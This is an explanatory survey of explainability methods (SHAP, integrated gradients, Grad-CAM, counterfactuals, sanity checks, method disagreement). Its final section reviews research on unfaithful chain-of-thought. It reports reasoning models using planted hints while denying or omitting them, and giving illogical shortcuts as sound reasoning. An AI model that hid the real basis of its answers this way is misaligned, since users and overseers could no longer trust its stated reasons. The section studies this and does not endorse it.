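SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the actual prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Feature i gets

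φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change on learning feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change from learning the feature, over every order in which one could learn the features.

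Suppose a bank scores applicants out of 100, and higher is better. One applicant's score is 50 with neither her income nor her debt known, 60 with only her income known, 40 with only her debt known, and 70 with both known.

| Order | Change from learning income | Change from learning debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 50 to 60: +10 | 60 to 70: +10 |
| Debt, then income | 40 to 70: +30 | 50 to 40: −10 |
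| Average | +20 | 0 |

Income gets 20 and debt gets 0, accounting for the rise from 50 to 70. The model does use debt, but the value is zero because debt's two effects cancel out on average. Perhaps a large loan generally counts against a person but counts in favor of someone with a high income, who has shown that she can manage it.

Suppose a second model actually ignores debt, and scores her 70 whenever it has her income and 50 whenever it doesn't. SHAP again gives 20 to income and 0 to debt, so a loan officer who sees only these two numbers can't tell the models apart. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, the Shapley-Taylor index, which also gives numbers to groups of features. For the original model, it gives +10 to income, −10 to debt and +20 to the pair. For the model that ignores debt, it gives +20 to income and 0 to both debt and the pair. This makes the explanation longer, since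 20 features form 190 pairs.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that add up to the prediction, give zero to missing features, and never give a feature less when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties.

The exact calculation is slow because even 20 features form more than a million sets. For models made of decision trees, a shortcut gives exact values. For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does. LIME gives more weight to variants that keep most of the original case, whereas Kernel SHAP also gives high weight to variants that keep almost none of it, because the effect of learning a feature first counts as much as the effect of learning it last.

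### Filling in the absent features

Most models can't run with the debt left blank, so "only her income known" needs a definition. One option is to fill in a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average debt. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a zero baseline can give odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Another option is to take the missing values from other applicants, known as background rows, and average the predictions. A third is to average only over values that are likely given what is known about her, which gives conditional Shapley values.

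The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income, giving 70 to high earners and 30 to low earners. Half of all applicants are high earners, so the average score is 50. Every high earner owns a home, and no low earner does. The applicant is a high earner who owns a home.

With background rows, knowing only that she owns a home leaves the score at 50, because half of the incomes drawn from those rows are high and half are low. Income therefore gets 20 and home ownership gets 0. The conditional version uses the same model and prediction, but knowing that she owns a home raises the score to 70, because home ownership implies a high income. Whichever feature comes first adds 20 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 10.

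Conditional values give credit to a feature the model never uses, and they require an estimate of how the features vary together, which is usually unknown. Using background rows avoids both problems but requires running the model on homeowners with low incomes, who don't exist in this example. The model wasn't trained on any such people, so its predictions for them may be meaningless.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values also gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't include. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help an auditor who suspects that a model depends indirectly on a feature its builders excluded, such as race. But in *The Many Shapley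 Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses the excluded feature directly.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice between background and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model or about the world. On real loan data, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those with the largest Shapley values. Resetting features in the order given by background values reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than using the conditional order. This is almost guaranteed for the simple model they used, since the background value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average. In another test, they simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values found more of the true genes, because they also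 gave credit to genes that the model didn't use but that were similar to ones it did.

A rejected applicant mainly needs to know about the model, so the version of SHAP that uses background rows suits her better. But she can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version she has. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *RelShap* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP uses background values by default.

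Even with background rows, the result depends on which rows the software draws. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, each time with a different sample of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on one large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Some of the variation may come from the sampling of feature sets, which the experiment didn't fully control.

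### Heatmaps for images

For a photograph, an attribution is a heatmap that shows the most important regions in the brightest colours. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the simplest approach, which is to cover one part of the image at a time and see how much the score for "cat" falls. This requires running the network separately for every patch.

Gradients are faster to compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives them for all pixels. The gradient of the "cat" score for a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned these rates into what it called saliency maps. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a model whose output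 rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no credit, even though the output depends only on that input.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline x′ is usually a black image. The attribution for pixel i is

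(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The integral is the average gradient along the way. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, for an average of 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

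The baseline matters here too. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network recognises a crow by its black feathers. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, each input gets half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for one input and 0 for the other, the input that starts at 0 gets all the credit. Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

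Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input equal to 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and offer new proofs from different sets of properties.

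Plain gradient maps have another weakness. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" can look almost the same as the map for "cat". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, address this by working with a late layer of the network instead of with pixels. Such a layer contains many small grids, called feature maps, each of which shows where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each feature map affects the score for a class, averaged over all positions, and uses the result as a weight:

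αₖ = average over positions of ∂(class score)/∂Aₖ

heatmap = the positive part of Σ αₖ × Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map. If a feature map that responds to whiskers has a large weight for "cat", the heatmap will be bright wherever there are whiskers. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, the "cat" heatmap covers only the cat and the "dog" heatmap only the dog. These heatmaps resemble those made by covering patches of the image, but take far less computation.

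Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell represents a 16-pixel-wide patch of a 224-pixel-wide photograph. They acknowledge that such a map can locate a cat without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat", so they combine it with a finer gradient-based map that picks out the stripes. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so a user can't see which parts of the picture counted against the prediction.

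### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that matters

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, lists counterfactuals and similar cases, along with feature attributions, as the most common explanations in decision support. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual doesn't divide up credit. To produce one for the refused applicant, the software has to

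find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) is 20% or less

where x is her application, x′ is an altered version and f is the model's predicted risk. Suppose her 27% would fall to 22% with two late payments and to 18% with one. With three late payments and an income of $52,000 instead of $38,000, it would be 19%. Either one late payment or the higher income would have got her the loan.

Which change is smaller depends on how many dollars of income count as much as one late payment. If it is $5,000, removing two late payments is a change of 2 units and the extra $14,000 is a change of 2.8, so the explanation mentions late payments. At $10,000 per late payment, the extra income is only 1.4 units, so the explanation mentions income instead. The model doesn't determine this rate, so the builder has to set it. The builder can also show several counterfactuals, or limit the search to things people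 can change, which would exclude age.

The bank can check a counterfactual by entering the altered application and running the model. If the risk comes out at 18%, the claim about the model is true, but it is less certain as advice. The calculation holds everything else fixed, but if the applicant raises her income by changing employer, her years in the current job go back to zero, which may increase her risk. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

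A counterfactual can mention a feature whose SHAP value is zero. Take the applicant who scored 70, and suppose the bank lends to people who score at least 65. If her score of 60 with only income known is an average over other people's debts, at least one of those debts would give her 60 or less, and the bank would refuse her. Her debt therefore helped decide the outcome, although its SHAP value is zero. But a counterfactual about debt wouldn't tell her how much her income had helped.

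Haag groups counterfactuals with their opposite, anchors, which describe changes that leave the prediction the same. For example, the model might refuse anyone with three late payments and an income below $43,000, whatever their debt. This anchor shows those applicants that reducing their debt alone would not change the decision.

### Similar training cases

A loan officer might prefer to see similar borrowers instead of numbers. The software can measure the distance between the applicant and each of the bank's 50,000 past borrowers, then show the closest five and whether they repaid. If four of them defaulted, a prediction that the applicant will default may seem reasonable.

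If the software compares only the input features, however, it doesn't use the model at all, and it would show the same five borrowers for any model trained on these records, even a bad one. These borrowers may be useful evidence about whether the applicant is likely to default, but they don't explain how the model reached 27%. To take the model into account, the software can compare the values that a late layer of the network calculates for each person. This finds borrowers whom the network represents similarly, though the officer may not see why they are similar.

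Neither version shows that these borrowers caused the prediction. To find out, the bank would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the 27% changed, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. In prototype networks, by contrast, comparisons with training examples are part of the calculation that produces the answer.

### What each output claims

The table gives the literal claim behind each kind of output, which is often narrower than "this feature was the reason".

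| Method | Input needed | Output | Literal claim about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions for many variants; a width σ | Coefficients for a few features | Near this case, this weighted sum approximates the model's predictions |
| SHAP, background rows | Predictions; a set of other cases | A number for each feature | Replacing other people's value with this one changes the prediction by this much, averaged over all orders |
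| SHAP, conditional | Predictions; an estimate of how features go together | A number for each feature | Learning this value changes the expected prediction by this much, averaged over all orders |
| Covering patches | Predictions for partly covered images | A number for each patch | Covering this patch lowers the score by this much |
| Gradient map | The network's gradients | A number for each pixel | A tiny change to this pixel would change the score at this rate |
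| Integrated gradients | Gradients; a baseline image | A number for each pixel | On a straight path from the baseline, this pixel accounts for this much of the change in score |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and gradients from a late layer | A coarse map | Patterns found here raise the class score, according to a linear approximation |
| Counterfactual | Predictions; a measure of distance | An altered case | The model decides this altered case differently |
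| Similar cases, by input features | Training data; a measure of distance | A few past cases | None |
| Similar cases, by network values | Training data; values from a late layer | A few past cases | The network represents these cases in a similar way |

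## Whether a post-hoc explanation is true of the model

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanation is that it can't be fully faithful. By "explanation" she means a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does, such as a short rule list fitted to a bank's neural network. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to the black box would equal it, and nobody would then need the black box.
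2. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. The user can't know whether the explanation in front of her is one of the wrong ones.
4. She can therefore trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

Her example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that nobody can trust explanations if a tenth of them are incorrect.

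### How far the argument holds

The first step is true of a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model. If five rules gave the same prediction as the bank's network for every possible applicant, the bank could switch the network off. But many post-hoc explanations describe only part of what a model does. For example, it may be completely true that the bank's network would have predicted a risk of 18% if the applicant had made one late payment instead of three, and that statement is far shorter than the network. The second step fails for such statements because they can omit most of the model without being wrong about it. It holds for surrogates, including LIME's, since a weighted sum can't exactly match a curved model even near one case.

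The third step is too strong. The bank can run the surrogate and the network on the same applicants and count how often they agree. That average isn't enough, because if the bank refuses only 10% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everybody agrees with the network 90% of the time and is wrong about every refusal. But the bank can also check each case, and withhold the explanation whenever the network refuses somebody the surrogate would accept. The third step is still right that some errors can't be found this way, since both models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and comparing their predictions can't reveal this.

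One of the two separate inferences in the fourth step is that an explanation with a 10% error rate is useless. Such explanations can be very useful to a developer looking for faults, because she will investigate each one anyway. A defendant who receives one explanation and can't investigate it is much worse off, and Rudin is writing about high-stakes decisions like the one about him. How accurate an explanation has to be depends on its use, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging explanations directly by how much they improve decisions.

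We also can't conclude from a bad explanation that the model is untrustworthy. A bank can trust a network because it has predicted the outcomes of thousands of past loans well, and a poor explanation doesn't change that record. Angelino and colleagues could measure the accuracy of COMPAS without any explanation of it. But a bad explanation does take away any assurance that the model has good reasons for its predictions, and a record of accuracy can't provide that assurance either.

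### Copying predictions and describing a computation

Rudin's best example is an explanation that matches a model's predictions well but misdescribes how the model makes them. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. In her datasets, race is correlated with both. An explanation could therefore reproduce such a model's predictions fairly accurately with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the model doesn't use race.

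Suppose a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and that 45 of 50 Black defendants and 5 of 50 white defendants have more than three. A surrogate that predicts arrest for every Black defendant and no white defendant agrees with the model in 90 of the 100 cases. It is still wrong about how the model made all 100 predictions, because the model uses the number of prior offences and not race.

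Somebody can expose the error by changing the race on a defendant's file and running the model again, because the prediction stays the same. Changing the number of prior offences from five to two does change the prediction. The surrogate was wrong because its builder used only real records, in which race and prior offences are correlated. LIME fits its surrogate to artificial variants, so if it varies race independently of prior offences, race will get a coefficient near zero. The drawback, as with SHAP's background rows, is that the model has to make predictions for unusual combinations of features.

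Outsiders can't run this experiment on COMPAS because its formula is secret. ProPublica instead fitted a linear model to the scores, found that its model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin rejects this inference because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and a linear model that can't fit a curve in age may partly compensate by using race. Even if COMPAS doesn't depend on race, it could still be unfair, as could the CORELS rules, which leave race out.

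Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and she accepts that they can be useful. In the imaginary court, the model does predict arrest for 90% of Black defendants and 10% of white ones, and a judge should probably know that. The statement becomes false only when someone adds that the model makes these predictions because of the defendants' race.

### The husky and the flute

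A heatmap can be accurate and still explain very little. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both may correctly mark where the network responded, but they look essentially the same.

She also criticises researchers for usually publishing only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees the husky's face lit up will assume that the network recognised the face, without seeing that the same face lights up in the map for "flute". If the maps are the same for every label, they will look just as convincing when the network is always wrong.

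We can't tell from one photograph how often this happens, and Grad-CAM did give different maps for the dog and the cat in the earlier example. But the comparison is easy to make, since anyone who can draw a map for the right answer can also draw one for a wrong answer. Rudin's explanation is that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whatever the label.

### Scrambling the network

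If a heatmap shows only the edges in a photograph, it should stay the same when everything the network has learned is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. This took 17 stages for their largest network, a widely used photograph classifier called Inception v3. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared the heatmaps of this network, which does no better than chance on new images, with those of a network trained on the true labels.

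Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially, as they should. Guided BackProp, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided BackProp with Grad-CAM and had picked out the tiger cat's stripes, did not change either.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so the photograph stays visible even when the gradients are random. But the scrambling did change which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it. When the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation)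 fell to zero almost at once. It stayed higher when they dropped the signs, as many published heatmaps do.

They also ran an edge detector, an image-processing program that uses no model or training. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A map can therefore look right because it traces the object's outline, so judging it by eye only tests its plausibility.

Later work weakened the checks without overturning them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated them, covering eight methods on images, and again found that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the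 shape. The heatmaps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. On these images, Guided BackProp passed as well as plain gradients did.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic fault in the checks, which reward a method if its map changes when the model's layers are randomized. A map of pure noise changes completely every time. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good score may come from that noise. A faithful map should also keep some of its features when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmap whether or not the upper layers are trained.

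When Binder's team covered parts of images with blurred patches instead, Guided BackProp was better than gradients or integrated gradients at identifying the parts that affected the prediction. Several members of the team had an interest in the outcome because they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that scores poorly on the checks. But their argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless of that interest.

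A failed check is therefore a reason to look more closely at a method, while a pass is only weak evidence in its favour. Researchers still treat a pass as stronger evidence than that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps change greatly when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although heatmaps of random noise would also change greatly.

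### Removing the important pixels

If a heatmap is right about which pixels matter, blanking out its top-ranked pixels should lower a network's accuracy more than blanking out others. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* why this test can mislead. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

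Their solution was to remove and retrain:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged images and measure their accuracy.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall more. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on 18 ways of ranking pixels, using three collections of photographs, which meant creating 540 altered datasets. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, was no better. Squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. The researchers couldn't say why, but noticed that these two variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others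 removed pixels scattered across the picture.

This last detail matters because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so if a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can use their neighbours instead. The same can happen with the earlier loan model that used only income, since home ownership matched income exactly. An explanation that ranks income first is correct about that model. But if the bank deletes income and retrains, the new model will use home ownership and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test.

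Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that features may be redundant and that the retrained network isn't the one the method explained. A drop in accuracy is good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered, but steady accuracy is much weaker evidence that the original network ignored them.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same test on a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, Guided BackProp and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods found pixels that mattered. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, so they blurred the maps from their own method, and its score rose to match Grad-CAM's. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, which suggests that maps score higher partly because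 they highlight compact regions.

The table sets the results of the three kinds of test side by side.

| Method | Weights randomised | Patches blurred, no retraining | Pixels removed, network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes, as it should | Worse than Guided BackProp | No better than random |
| Guided BackProp | Doesn't change | Better than gradients and integrated gradients | No better than random |
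| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than Guided BackProp | No better than random |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, as it should | Not compared | Finds important pixels |

Guided BackProp is among the best or worst methods, depending on the test. Grad-CAM has the most consistent record, though on only two of the three tests, and its maps are coarse.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners face the same uncertainty when two of these methods explain one prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They knew the methods' raw numbers were on different scales, so they rarely compared them and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what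 order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that the two methods have in common. Suppose LIME's top three for an applicant are late payments, income and debt, and SHAP's are income, late payments and years in job. Two of the three match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position in both lists, so here it is zero.

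"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

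Krishna's team suggests that as models become more complex, different methods may produce "differently false explanations". But some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS records, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how fast the prediction changes with a feature. The second also accounts for how large the feature is, or how far it is from a baseline.

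A feature's gradient and its integrated gradient can differ while both are true of the model. Suppose each late payment adds five points of risk, and an applicant has exactly the average number of late payments. Late payments have a large gradient because one more would raise her risk by five points. Their integrated gradient is zero when the baseline is the average applicant, because she has the same number of late payments as the baseline. The loan officer can't easily tell the two measures apart because the screen labels both "importance".

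In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Letting people choose freely is also risky because explanations can be manipulated.

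*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much they agree. This changes the model to suit the explanations. The resulting model may be easier to describe, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can share a flaw.

Some instability may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, reports a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features overlap strongly. Suppose the bank where high earners all own homes trains two equally accurate models, one of which uses income and the other home ownership. A ranking that is true of each model puts income first for one and home ownership first for the other, so it isn't stable. Keeping the same ranking for both makes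 it false of one of them. The bank can avoid both problems only by leaving the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

The preprint describes its core proof as a four-line contradiction. The proof assumes only that several equally good models exist, as in Rudin's Rashomon set. A computer check confirms that the conclusion follows, but it can't show whether a user needs all three properties. A refused applicant can do without stability because only one model refused her, but a regulator who wants to know which features drive lending decisions in general needs it.

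### What an attribution can't tell the user

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods and models, such inferences can be no better than guessing.

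The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP with background rows.

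An example with one feature shows the problem. An applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline is two other people, who earn $20,000 and $80,000. Two models score all three as follows, where higher is better.

| | $20,000 | $40,000 (the applicant) | $80,000 | Effect of an extra $1,000 for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 50 | 40 | +1 point |
| Model B | 20 | 50 | 40 | −1 point |

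The average baseline score is 30 in both models, so completeness requires an attribution of 50 − 30 = +20 for income in both. A loan officer who sees "+20" may tell the applicant that a higher income would help, which is true under Model A and false under Model B. If the other two people had each scored 50 under Model A, the attribution would have been zero, even though the model's scores for incomes near $40,000 would have been the same.

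Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist under two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case being explained, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in the chosen way near the case and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, while linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, do not.

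The result is a limit on any rule for reading attributions. Suppose the loan officer wants to detect models in which more income hurts. Her rule has a sensitivity, the chance that it flags such a model, and a specificity, the chance that it clears a model in which more income helps. The theorem takes each on the model that is hardest for her rule, and shows that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would score 2, and a coin flip scores 1. The attribution alone therefore guarantees her nothing better than the coin.

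This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether the same problem arises in the models people actually train. Bilodeau's team proved that, for a simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, and used each attribution method to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

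A Shapley value compares the applicant with other people and isn't meant to predict the effect of a change, so the theorem doesn't make any Shapley value false. It shows that a true value can be useless to a reader who wants to know what a change would do, and the clinical-trial study suggests that readers do want to know this.

Other tools can answer that question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is completely reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. If there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs will detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this won't work for every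 pixel in a photograph. But the bank can find out whether a $5,000 raise would help the applicant by entering $45,000 and running its model once.

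## Explanations that language models write

When a language model handles the loan application, the applicant can read its reasons without any training. But the model writes the reasons the same way it writes the decision, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. The reasons therefore may not match the computation that led to "refuse".

### Before the answer or after it

Suppose the model writes "refuse" and then adds that the applicant has too many late payments. This rationale can't have influenced the decision, because the model had already written "refuse". The rationale may still be correct, if the late payments led the model to write both "refuse" and the sentence about them.

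A chain of thought can influence the answer because its steps become part of the model's input. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that steps written before the answer don't necessarily influence it. The network may arrive at "refuse" while processing the application and then write steps that lead to that answer. The paper calls such reasoning "post-hoc" even though it comes before the answer.

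A chain of thought can also mislead when the answer depends on it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because it wrote "her job history looks unstable", but it would have written "her job history looks steady" if she had lived in a different postcode. Deleting the sentence would change the decision, but a reader would not learn from it that her postcode mattered.

### Planting a hint

The bank could test whether the postcode affected the model's output by changing it and running the model again. Researchers test chains of thought in a similar way. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours B. If the model switches from A to B, the hint probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint or gives only other reasons for B.

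Miles Turpin and others ran an early version of this test in 2023. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the bias was in the worked examples that came before the question. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't refer to the examples.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), earlier researchers found that some of these models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint.

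The result of a check depends heavily on which of the two texts a person reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose developers have published the parameters). The table shows where the models acknowledged the hint. The 32.3% is the remainder after subtracting the three published figures from 100%.

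| | Answer acknowledges the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text acknowledges the hint | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A user would have learned about the hint in about a third of these cases by reading only the answers, and in almost nine out of ten by reading the thinking text. The gap varied widely and appeared in more than 90% of cases for some combinations of model and hint. Commercial models may behave differently. Even the figures for the thinking text may be too favorable, because a model can acknowledge a hint without stating that it decided the answer.

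The hint test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might be almost evenly split between A and B, and the hint might tip it towards B. If the text then gives other considerations that really did count in favour of B, it is accurate but incomplete. But the omission is serious if the missing factor is the one the reader most needs to know about, for example if an applicant's postcode tipped the decision.

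Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for problems without them. One such problem is the illogical shortcut, where the text presents a step that plainly doesn't follow as sound. The researchers confirmed illogical shortcuts on 13 of 69 questions for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on 5 of 114 when the same model wrote an extended thinking text.

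The researchers then gave each model its own work in a new conversation and asked it to pick out clearly illogical steps. Claude flagged all 13 questions with such steps, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models are aware of making these errors. This is weak evidence, because Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 questions where the researchers had confirmed there was no such error. Also, a model that recognises an illogical step on a second reading may not have detected it while writing.

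### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Lanham's team instead changed the reasoning itself. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning did not affect the answer.

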